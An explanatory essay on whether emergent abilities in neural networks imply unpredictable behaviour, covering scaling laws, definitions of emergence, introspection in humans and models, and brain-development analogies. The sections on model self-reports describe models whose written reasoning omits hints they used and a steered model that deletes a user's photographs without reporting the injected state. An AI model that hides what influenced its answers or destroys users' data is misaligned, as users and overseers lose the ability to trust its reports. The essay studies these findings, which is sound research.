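# Do emergent capabilities in neural networks justify concern about unpredictable behaviour?

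## What do "emergent" and "unpredictable" mean when said of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small connected units, called neurons after brain cells. Each neuron takes in several numbers, combines them into one and passes the result on. The neurons sit in layers, as the Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* explains, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. The largest networks have billions or even trillions of parameters.

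Researchers often describe the abilities of neural networks as "emergent", and many people infer that the networks will behave unpredictably. "Emergent" and "unpredictable" each have several meanings, and how worried we should be depends a good deal on which meanings the speaker intends.

### Training, loss and the scaling law

A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the network's parameters, which start as random numbers and at first produce only noise. The program gives the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and uses a calculation called backpropagation to work out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error. It then adjusts the parameters and repeats the process with new examples. According to an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, programmers choose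 the network's structure and learning procedure but never enter facts such as "apples grow on trees", which the trained network can still use.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the Google executive James Manyika gave the example of "peanut butter and", which is usually followed by "jelly". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this initial training, most current models are trained further to follow instructions or carry out tasks as agents.

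Training reduces an error called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "jelly" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if the model gave it one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

That one number turns out to be rather easy to forecast. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web, and measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. As long as training data and computation were plentiful, the results fitted a short formula:

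L(N) = (c/N)^a

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants fitted to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues found a to be about 0.076. If a is 0.08, ten times the parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.08), or 0.83, a cut of about 17%. Halving the loss would take nearly 6,000 times the parameters. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same proportion, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models.

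The loss cannot fall to zero, because some of what people write next is unpredictable. A common newer form of the power law therefore adds a floor, L∞: L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C stands for parameters, data or computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats even this as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Researchers usually fit such laws while holding the type of network and the training data fixed, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that the formula and its constants may change with the type of network and the range of sizes. No one knows for certain why the loss follows a power law. One proposal, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) discusses, is that a model learns a large number of separate tasks, a few of which affect the loss a great deal and most of which affect it very little. Many small steps would then add up to a smooth curve.

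If that is right, a smooth loss is compatible with sudden changes underneath. Even without that proposal, it is clear that the average can hide a lot. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum. A model that went from hopeless to perfect at sums might reduce its loss on those tokens by 7, but its overall loss by only 0.000007, which is too little to notice on the curve. Most of the argument about emergence is about this contrast between a predictable loss and surprising individual abilities, which Ganguli and colleagues drew attention to in 2022.

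### Three meanings of "emergent"

The loosest meaning of "emergent" is "not designed by anyone". People design a car, so its parts more or less explain it, but a network's designers specify only a simple structure and a training procedure. For that reason, CSET counts every ability a network acquires as emergent. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), borrowing his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the developer to a gardener who controls the water, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. This seems right, but it is equally true of a small network that sorts film reviews into good and bad, so being undesigned can't be what makes an ability alarming.

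"Not designed" can also mean either that nothing in the training data could have taught the model the ability, or only that the developers did not know the data would teach it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) distinguish these claims in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*. ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves fit only the second, since the web is full of records of chess games. Establishing the first would require tracing a model's answers back through its training text, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for doing so and no ability that met the standard. People easily confuse the two claims. In a well-known example, CBS News presented Bengali as a language that a Google system had not been trained on, but researchers quoted by AIwire (2023) replied that the training had most likely included it.

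Research on language models usually uses "emergent" more narrowly, for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made the term popular, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. CSET points out that this definition, taken literally, would cover any gradual improvement. A professional basketball player has abilities he lacked at the age of five, but he gained them through years of small improvements. Wei and colleagues clearly meant something stronger and more interesting, because they add elsewhere in the paper that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the ability.

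Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to equating emergence with a jump, which they observe is what most of the roughly 100 papers reviewed by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* do. They point out that researchers who study complex systems have long used the word differently. On their account, a system has emergent properties when it can be described in a new and simpler way that still predicts what it will do. Their example is a fluid, whose behaviour can be predicted from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Nothing about this simpler description requires an abrupt change.

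Emergence of this kind makes a system easier to predict, which is close to the opposite of what the word suggests in public debate. An engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because the simpler description is good enough. So to show that a language model's ability is emergent in this sense, a researcher has to look inside the network for a compact structure that does the work. A jump in a test score is not enough. Krakauer and colleagues give the case of a computer program that does nothing useful until its last loop is in place: its performance leaps when the loop goes in, and no new description has appeared. In the other direction they discuss a network that learned from legal moves in the board game Othello, and that seems to have formed an internal picture of the board with no increase in size at all. (They are cautious about this one, since later work suggested that the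 picture might be a large bag of rules of thumb.)

They also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex results, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, whose response to pressure nobody designed. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system absorbs its complexity from rich surroundings, as brains, economies and language models do. A language model has taken in an enormous amount of human writing, and the more of the world that writing already describes, the less surprising it is when the model turns out to handle some part of it.

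Krakauer and colleagues define emergence more strictly than many. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack. He agrees with them, though, that abrupt change is separate from emergence. Water's density changes abruptly when it boils, yet he considers the difference between liquid and gas one of degree, while glass acquires new properties as it cools with no abrupt change. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) goes further, arguing both that language models' abilities are emergent in the complex-systems sense and that the models' behaviour exceeds our predictions. By McKenzie's definition, the first claim is almost automatically true, because no single artificial neuron can write a sentence, but the second needs separate evidence.

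### What exactly is hard to predict

"Unpredictable" can refer to several kinds of uncertainty. Take the ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. Researchers may not know whether any future model will have it. They may be confident that it will come, but not know at what model size or after how much training. They may know both and still misjudge how strong it will be, such as whether the model will find one flaw in a hundred or nearly all of them. Even if they knew all three, they might not know whether the model would report a flaw it found, exploit it or ignore it.

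A good scaling law for test scores would help predict when an ability will appear and how strong it will be, but only for abilities that somebody had thought to test. CSET stresses this limit and adds that the uncertainty continues after training. Asking a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its mathematics with no further training, so an ability may go unnoticed in a finished model until someone finds the right way to elicit it. For this reason, tests generally cannot show that a model lacks an ability.

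Whether something is unpredictable also depends on what counts as a prediction. McKenzie distinguishes between deducing a property of the whole from its parts, foreseeing a discovery before anyone makes it, and calculating the path of a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Physicists did not foresee superconductivity, but they later explained it. McKenzie notes that surprise depends partly on the observer. A developer's failure to foresee an ability is therefore evidence about the state of forecasting, but perhaps only weak evidence that the ability was unforeseeable.

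### Capability and disposition

The question of what a model will do with an ability concerns its dispositions, whereas the other three concern its capabilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition of capability: a system can do a thing if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A disposition is a tendency to do something in given circumstances. The standard example, repeated in *Extended Intelligence* (2022), is fragility: a glass standing safely on a shelf is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Likewise, nobody may notice a model's tendency to flatter its users or to take risks until the right situation comes up.

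Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the distinction into mathematics. Their word for dispositions is "propensities". For capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so the formula for a propensity multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band of good values in the middle. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the first and a reckless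 one takes the last, even if both can calculate the averages.

The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The propensities they estimated from one set of questions predicted the models' behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. The questions were deliberately easy and multiple-choice, so the results don't show that this method can forecast what an agent will do over a long task. They are still evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its propensities as well as its abilities, and that propensities can be measured.

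### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, one can write out the common argument for expecting trouble:

1. We do not understand our own minds, so we should not expect to understand machines that rival them.
2. Training a neural network is much like the development of a brain.
3. Abilities have appeared suddenly in neural networks, and nobody foresaw them.
4. Therefore we should expect neural networks to behave in ways that nobody foresees.

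Few people state this argument in full, but its parts are common. When a CBS News reporter asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why the company had released a system it did not fully understand, he answered that he didn't think we fully understand the human mind either. He meant this as reassurance, though the argument above uses the same thought as a warning. Amodei lists the development of the human brain, along with economies, snowflakes and AI systems, among the things we understand in principle but not in detail. In Next Big Idea Club's *Where Intelligence Really Comes From*, McClelland and Suri, who wrote *The Emergent Mind*, describe both human and artificial intelligence as emergent processes of neural networks. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, states the conclusion most bluntly, calling AI models "unpredictable digital brains" on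 its website and saying that nobody can predict their behaviour.

The first two premises are analogies, but the third reports observations, so it could be true even if both analogies failed. The third premise is about capability, while the conclusion is about what networks will do. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, which its supporters seldom state, that unforeseen abilities tend to bring unforeseen behaviour.

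## Does our poor understanding of our own minds tell us anything about machines?

Few people would dispute Sundar Pichai's remark that we do not fully understand the human mind, but it is less clear which parts we fail to understand and whether that matters much for predicting what a mind will do. The most direct evidence concerns introspection, the ability to observe one's own thoughts. Psychologists have tested it for half a century, usually by influencing people's choices without their knowledge and then asking them to explain those choices.

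### Explanations that people invent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

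Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have been embarrassed to admit to something so silly. Embarrassment is less likely to explain another of their results. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those reasons may also have been true, since a word pair could be one cause among several.

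Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found helped no one. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

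Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain themselves in this way are consulting a theory, mostly supplied by their culture, about what usually causes what. Nisbett tested this with a colleague, Bellows. They gave women a job applicant's file, varied five facts in it (such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk), and asked how much each fact had influenced their opinion of her. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed how much such facts would matter. For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, where the culture has firm ideas about what should count, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the facts' real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The outsiders' guesses reached 0.98. For judgements of how likeable she was, the women's reports had a correlation of −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson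 concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Other researchers have caught individuals inventing reasons for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps immediately, and at most 26% including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Some explained their choice by features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Raters who did not know which explanations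 followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit. These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that cannot be the real ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that the reasons people give for choices they did make are equally hollow, but the experiments don't prove this.

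The most vivid case comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. As Gazzaniga (1998) explains, each half processes what appears on the opposite side and controls the opposite hand. Experimenters showed one patient's left half a chicken claw and his right half a snow scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Only the left half could talk, and it had received no information about the snow. According to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, the patient immediately explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

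These studies all concern the causes of behaviour, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that we know even our present experience well. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he asks how much of our field of vision looks clear at any moment, whether joy is anything more than bodily sensations, and whether thinking feels like anything beyond images and emotions. These questions should be easy if introspection is reliable, yet people hesitate and disagree. He concludes that we are "broadly inept" at introspection, and that philosophers who treat the mind as better known than the outside world have it almost exactly backwards. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, reply that such arguments confuse being aware of an experience with judging what kind of experience it is. The distinction seems fair, but a report in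 words is always a judgement, and we would be asking a machine for judgements.

### When people know their own reasons

More recent work has found better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. When 147 decision scientists predicted the figure for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only 3 of them guessed 0.80 or higher.

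Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's rule. They showed the same choices to other people and paid them to work out the chooser's weights. For homes, the choosers' own reports still accounted for twice as much of the variation in the weights as these observers' estimates did, and for films five times as much. So the choosers probably had some real access to their own thinking. It helped that the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and had set out the attributes for them. People did less well at describing how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, when guessing would have got one in six right.

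These results conflict with the stocking study less than they appear to. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argues that readers of the study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the weave and chose the fourth pair without knowing that its position influenced her comparison. People seem to be fairly good at reporting what they deliberately considered but poor at detecting influences they have no reason to suspect. When they can't detect an influence, they often invent a plausible explanation without realising it.

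### From human minds to machines

At least three arguments lead from here to machines, and people tend to run them together. The simplest is the generalisation that because human minds surprise themselves, artificial minds will be surprising too. But in these experiments the subjects are surprised by their own behaviour. To someone who has run the stocking study, shoppers are quite predictable as a group, even though none of them can explain the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson did not foresee it either. They discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They report that their guesses about what would sway people were generally no better than their subjects', so they had to learn by measuring. If machines resemble us in this respect, we should distrust their explanations of themselves and rely on experiments, but it doesn't follow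 that the experiments will fail.

Our poor understanding of minds does not make it hopeless to predict what AI systems will do, but it leaves developers dependent on experience. Experience can go a long way. Engineers built and sold steam engines for about a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. Both groups could still predict a good deal. AI researchers likewise use the scaling law for loss without knowing for certain why it holds. However, experience is a much weaker guide outside the range where people gathered it, and the builders of steam engines learned about exploding boilers from accidents. AI developers leave that range whenever they train a model much larger than the last or give one a new kind of task.

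People also predict one another every day without a theory of the mind or accurate introspection. The outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study guessed almost perfectly what would affect a judgement of intelligence. But that skill depends on shared biology and upbringing, and it failed even between humans when their culture offered no ready explanation. A language model has learned a great deal of human culture from text, but it has no human body or childhood. Guesses based on how a person would behave will therefore often be right about a model, but there may be little warning when they are wrong.

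The remaining argument is that nobody has a general theory of minds that could predict how a new kind of mind would behave. This seems to be true, and it is the hardest of the three arguments to dismiss. Without such a theory, nobody can deduce whether a large network will behave well or badly, so the argument counts equally against confident reassurance and confident alarm. It supports wide uncertainty wherever there are no measurements. How long that uncertainty lasts depends on what researchers can measure, which is very different for networks and brains.

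### Complete access to a chip

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a human brain. Researchers who have an artificial network's parameters can read every number inside it, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. This access does not guarantee that they will understand the network.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that idea on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood and that ran early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, or switches. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip as it started up three video games, record every switch, and analyse the data with the standard methods of neuroscience.

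One such method is to damage a part and see what stops working. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors mattered to only one game, but each does a small, general job, such as forming part of a circuit that adds, which that game happened to need when the others did not. A careless researcher might have mistaken one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they knew that these transistors had no direct connection with brightness.

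A student of electrical engineering would explain the chip as a machine that fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. None of the methods produced that explanation, even though the record was complete and free of errors. The researchers lacked a description at the right level, similar to the compact descriptions that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence.

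The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording applied the methods simply and to only three games, and they acknowledge that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. Neural network researchers can do roughly that because they choose the inputs. But a trained network may be harder to understand in another way, because it may have no modules, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip in tidy ones.

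The chip also shows that people can predict a machine's behaviour without understanding how it works. The simulation could run the games, so anyone could find out what the chip would do with a given input by trying it. Developers can do the same with a language model by running it on many prompts, apart from the random choice of each token. But they can't try every prompt, and an explanation of how the network works would be most valuable for the untried ones, because developers could reason from it about what the model would do.

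### What models report about themselves

A model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, so asking it is much easier than examining its network but less reliable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. Some pathways in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while others computed its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. People explain addition that way in the text the model learned from, so its mistake resembles the one Nisbett and Wilson described, in which people give an explanation learned from their culture instead of describing the real process.

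Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Researchers have tested this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of cases. It also describes a 2023 experiment, similar to the one with the stockings, in which models started choosing the first option when the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt. Written reasoning may still contain much useful information, but if it doesn't mention an influence, that is poor evidence that the influence was absent.

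Some apparent successes at introspection by models fail Nisbett and Wilson's rule. One study found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, after writing a sentence. Later work, summarised in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to predict their own behaviour do it better than other models trained to predict them. Morris and colleagues found the equivalent in people.

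A more direct test is to insert a concept into the network and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity inside Anthropic's Claude models when a prompt mentioned a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the network while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the idea, and it had to report the injection before using the word, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and the standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

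Lindsey calls this ability highly unreliable and warns that models may make up the details of what an injected thought is like. The models he tested are also well behind today's best. Still, a 20% success rate with no false alarms is hard to put down to luck, and the dispute is over what the models are detecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that the models were detecting anything unusual, rather than injected thoughts in particular. They added a condition in which they left the network alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Two of the open models they tested had matched Claude's pattern in the original experiment, but both often mistook this instruction for an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two apart.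 Singh and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment has not established introspection in models, though they do not claim that models lack it.

Two other studies looked for the mechanism behind the reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the network's internal state while keeping the visible text fixed, and found support for a causal link between the change and the report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in an open model, Gemma 3 27B, to a two-stage circuit in which some features respond to the injected pattern and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Before its later training, the same model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Experiments on another model suggest that the ability comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Weakening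 Gemma's trained tendency to refuse requests raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also led to false alarms in 7.3% of trials. A model's reports about itself evidently depend a good deal on how its developers trained it to talk.

The clearest gap between a model's reports and its behaviour comes from an experiment on "pain", which does not require the models to feel anything. Earlier researchers had found a pattern of activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear or sadness. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this pattern to three fairly small open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under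 a similar pattern for sadness. We would expect a person who lashes out in pain to be able to say that something hurts, so human behaviour is a poor guide here.

The state was easy to detect by other means. A probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads the network's internal activity, distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After a little extra training, the two smaller models also reported the state correctly every time on new tasks. Someone using the probe could therefore have learned more about the model's state than its answers revealed, and used that to anticipate the deletions. But Ferrara knew which state to look for because he had put it there. A probe needs labelled examples to learn from, and nobody can label examples of a state they haven't thought of.

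## Is training a neural network like the development of a brain?

The usual argument for expecting trouble is based on a comparison between training a network and the development of a brain. People often switch between two versions of this comparison. If training is like one child's learning, the network should go through something like a childhood, and new abilities may arrive in leaps. If training is like evolution, the trained network corresponds to the human species, and the more worrying implication is that it may end up with aims its training never selected for.

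### Learning in stages

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes "illuminating parallels" between the development of language models and that of children. The parallel with the strongest mathematical support is learning in stages. Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animal and plant, before finer ones, such as bird and fish, and the way they categorize things may change abruptly after a long period of little change. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) proves that a very simple network can learn in the same way.

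The network receives an item (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and has to output its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. Two sets of parameters lie between input and output, and the training program adjusts both a little after each example. Each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, so two sets of parameters can't compute anything that one set couldn't. Using two sets changes only how the network learns, and the equations for that learning are still simple enough to solve exactly.

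The researchers used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to split the training data into separate distinctions. Each distinction has a strength, s, which measures how much of the data it explains. Animal versus plant is stronger than bird versus fish because it tells the network something about all four items. If a is the network's current grasp of a distinction, which starts close to zero and ends at s, their solution is equivalent to:

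da/dt = (2/τ) × a × (s − a)

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that depends on the size of the adjustments. The rate of learning is proportional to what the network has already learned (a) multiplied by what it still has to learn (s − a). Learning is therefore slow at first, then speeds up and finally levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve. The slow start comes from having two sets of parameters. A change to one set affects the output in proportion to the size of the other, so while both are tiny, changing either has little effect. With a single set, the factor a disappears, leaving da/dt = (s − a)/τ, and learning is fastest at the beginning.

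A distinction of strength s takes about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε) to learn from a small starting value ε. If ε is 0.001, a distinction with a strength of 4 takes 2.1τ, and one with a strength of 1 takes 6.9τ. When the network has almost fully learned the stronger distinction, it has learned only about 6% of the weaker one. A network with one set of parameters would take 8.3τ to learn the stronger distinction and 6.9τ to learn the weaker, so it would learn both at roughly the same time and show no stages. Smaller starting values lengthen the wait before the rise but not the rise itself, so the jump can look arbitrarily sharp on a graph of the whole run.

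The same equations produce temporary errors like those children make. Children sometimes say that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience. In the network, the prediction that a salmon can fly rises early in training and later falls. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, and because the canary flies, its prediction of flight rises for every animal. The error goes away only when the network learns to separate birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with only one layer of weights never makes this kind of temporary error.

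This model shows that gradual training can produce sudden jumps in learning. The jumps are predictable in principle, because anyone who knew the strength of each distinction in the data could calculate when the network would learn it. Nobody has that information for a language model trained on trillions of words. The model is also linear, unlike real networks, although an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network separated animals from plants, and then birds from fish, in much the same way.

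### Early experience with lasting effects

Brains are also especially sensitive to some kinds of experience early in life. A kitten that cannot use one eye during its first months may never see well with it, and a child whose cataract goes untreated for too long may have poor sight even after successful surgery. Biologists usually attribute these "critical periods" to chemical changes in the brain. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found similar periods in artificial neural networks, which have no such chemistry.

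Researchers trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. To imitate a cataract, they blurred the photographs for the first part of training by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. Every network then got 160 more passes through the clear photographs. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times normal. In another experiment, they blurred the photographs for just 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most damage during the early period of rapid learning and little or none when it came late. Experimenters have measured a similar pattern in kittens.

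Some of the details match as well. Turning the photographs upside down early in training did no lasting harm, and adult humans can also adapt to an inverted view of the world. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less damage than blurring them. The researchers suggest that blur wrongly teaches the network that the world has no fine detail, whereas noise teaches it nothing. They also measured how strongly the network's output depended on its parameters. This rose steeply at first, then fell while accuracy kept improving, much as a young brain grows too many connections and later prunes them. After the fall, the network could no longer reorganise itself. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extends the result to the kind of network that Saxe and colleagues analysed.

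Someone forecasting from human development would have been right about the blurred photographs but wrong about how language models learn languages. People find it harder to learn a second language after childhood, but adults who emigrate seldom forget their first. Young children can lose theirs completely. Adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families as children no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived there for as long as eight years. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models from scratch on pairs of languages and varied when the second language began. The models learned the second language at least as well after the first as alongside it, and they forgot the first once they stopped training on it. To make the models learn a later language less easily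 and retain the first, as people do, the researchers had to add a penalty that made the parameters harder to change after the first language.

### The order in which children and models learn language

Language gives researchers a more direct comparison, because they can test a model every few steps of its training. For *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, each with a different random seed, and compared the results with the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children first produced simple sentences, then questions beginning with words like "what", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". On grammar tests matched to these three stages, 46 of the 48 models learned in the same order, whereas a random order would match one time in six.

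This striking agreement may not mean that the models and children learn in similar ways. The children had to produce the structures, while the models only had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. In many test sentences the noun nearest the verb agreed with it, so a model could succeed without identifying the subject. When Evanson and colleagues looked only at sentences where this shortcut failed, the models did no better than chance on the relative clauses and barely reached chance on the questions. A larger GPT-2, trained on far more text, got more than 75% of such sentences right. Simple sentences may also come first for both kinds of learner because they are more common, in which case the shared order is due more to the language than to how the learners work.

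Children and language models learn single words in quite different orders. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) traced when four models learned each of 611 words, taken from a checklist that psychologists give to parents. How often a word occurred in the training text accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it. For children, word frequency in the speech they hear accounted for about 1%. Children learn words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness made no significant difference to the models. Children learning English also tend to learn nouns before verbs and adjectives, whereas the two models that read only from left to right, as today's chatbots do, learned nouns later.

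The order in which a model learns skills also depends on its training text. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), a study of verbs, found that models trained on speech to children learned the meanings of verbs well before they improved at grammar. In models trained on written text, the two developed more closely together. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn skills in the same order as a child.

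### What a child has that a network lacks

A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure from evolution. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of it is specific to language. As *A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) explains, some linguists think that children are born with all the categories of grammar, and others think that these categories are inborn but become available on a biological timetable. A rival view is that the order in which children acquire the categories depends on what they hear and on the general limits on their thinking. A language model starts from random parameters and has no biological timetable, so training has to produce some of the structure that evolution gave the child.

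Language models are trained on far more words than a child encounters. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, put a young child's experience at roughly 10 million to 100 million words and the training text of many current language models at 1 trillion to 10 trillion, which is at least 10,000 times as much. Scientists who use language models to study children often train small ones on about as many words as a child encounters, but Feng and Frank say that even these are not meant to reproduce how children learn.

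A child can also see, touch and move things, and learns to talk with people who are doing the same. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a child learning a language needs to share a space with the people speaking it. When a parent holds up a cup and names it, the child doesn't have to infer the meaning from thousands of sentences about cups. This may explain why children learn concrete words early and why their learning depends much less than a model's on how often a word appears. Some current models also learn from images and from acting in simulated or real surroundings, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it.

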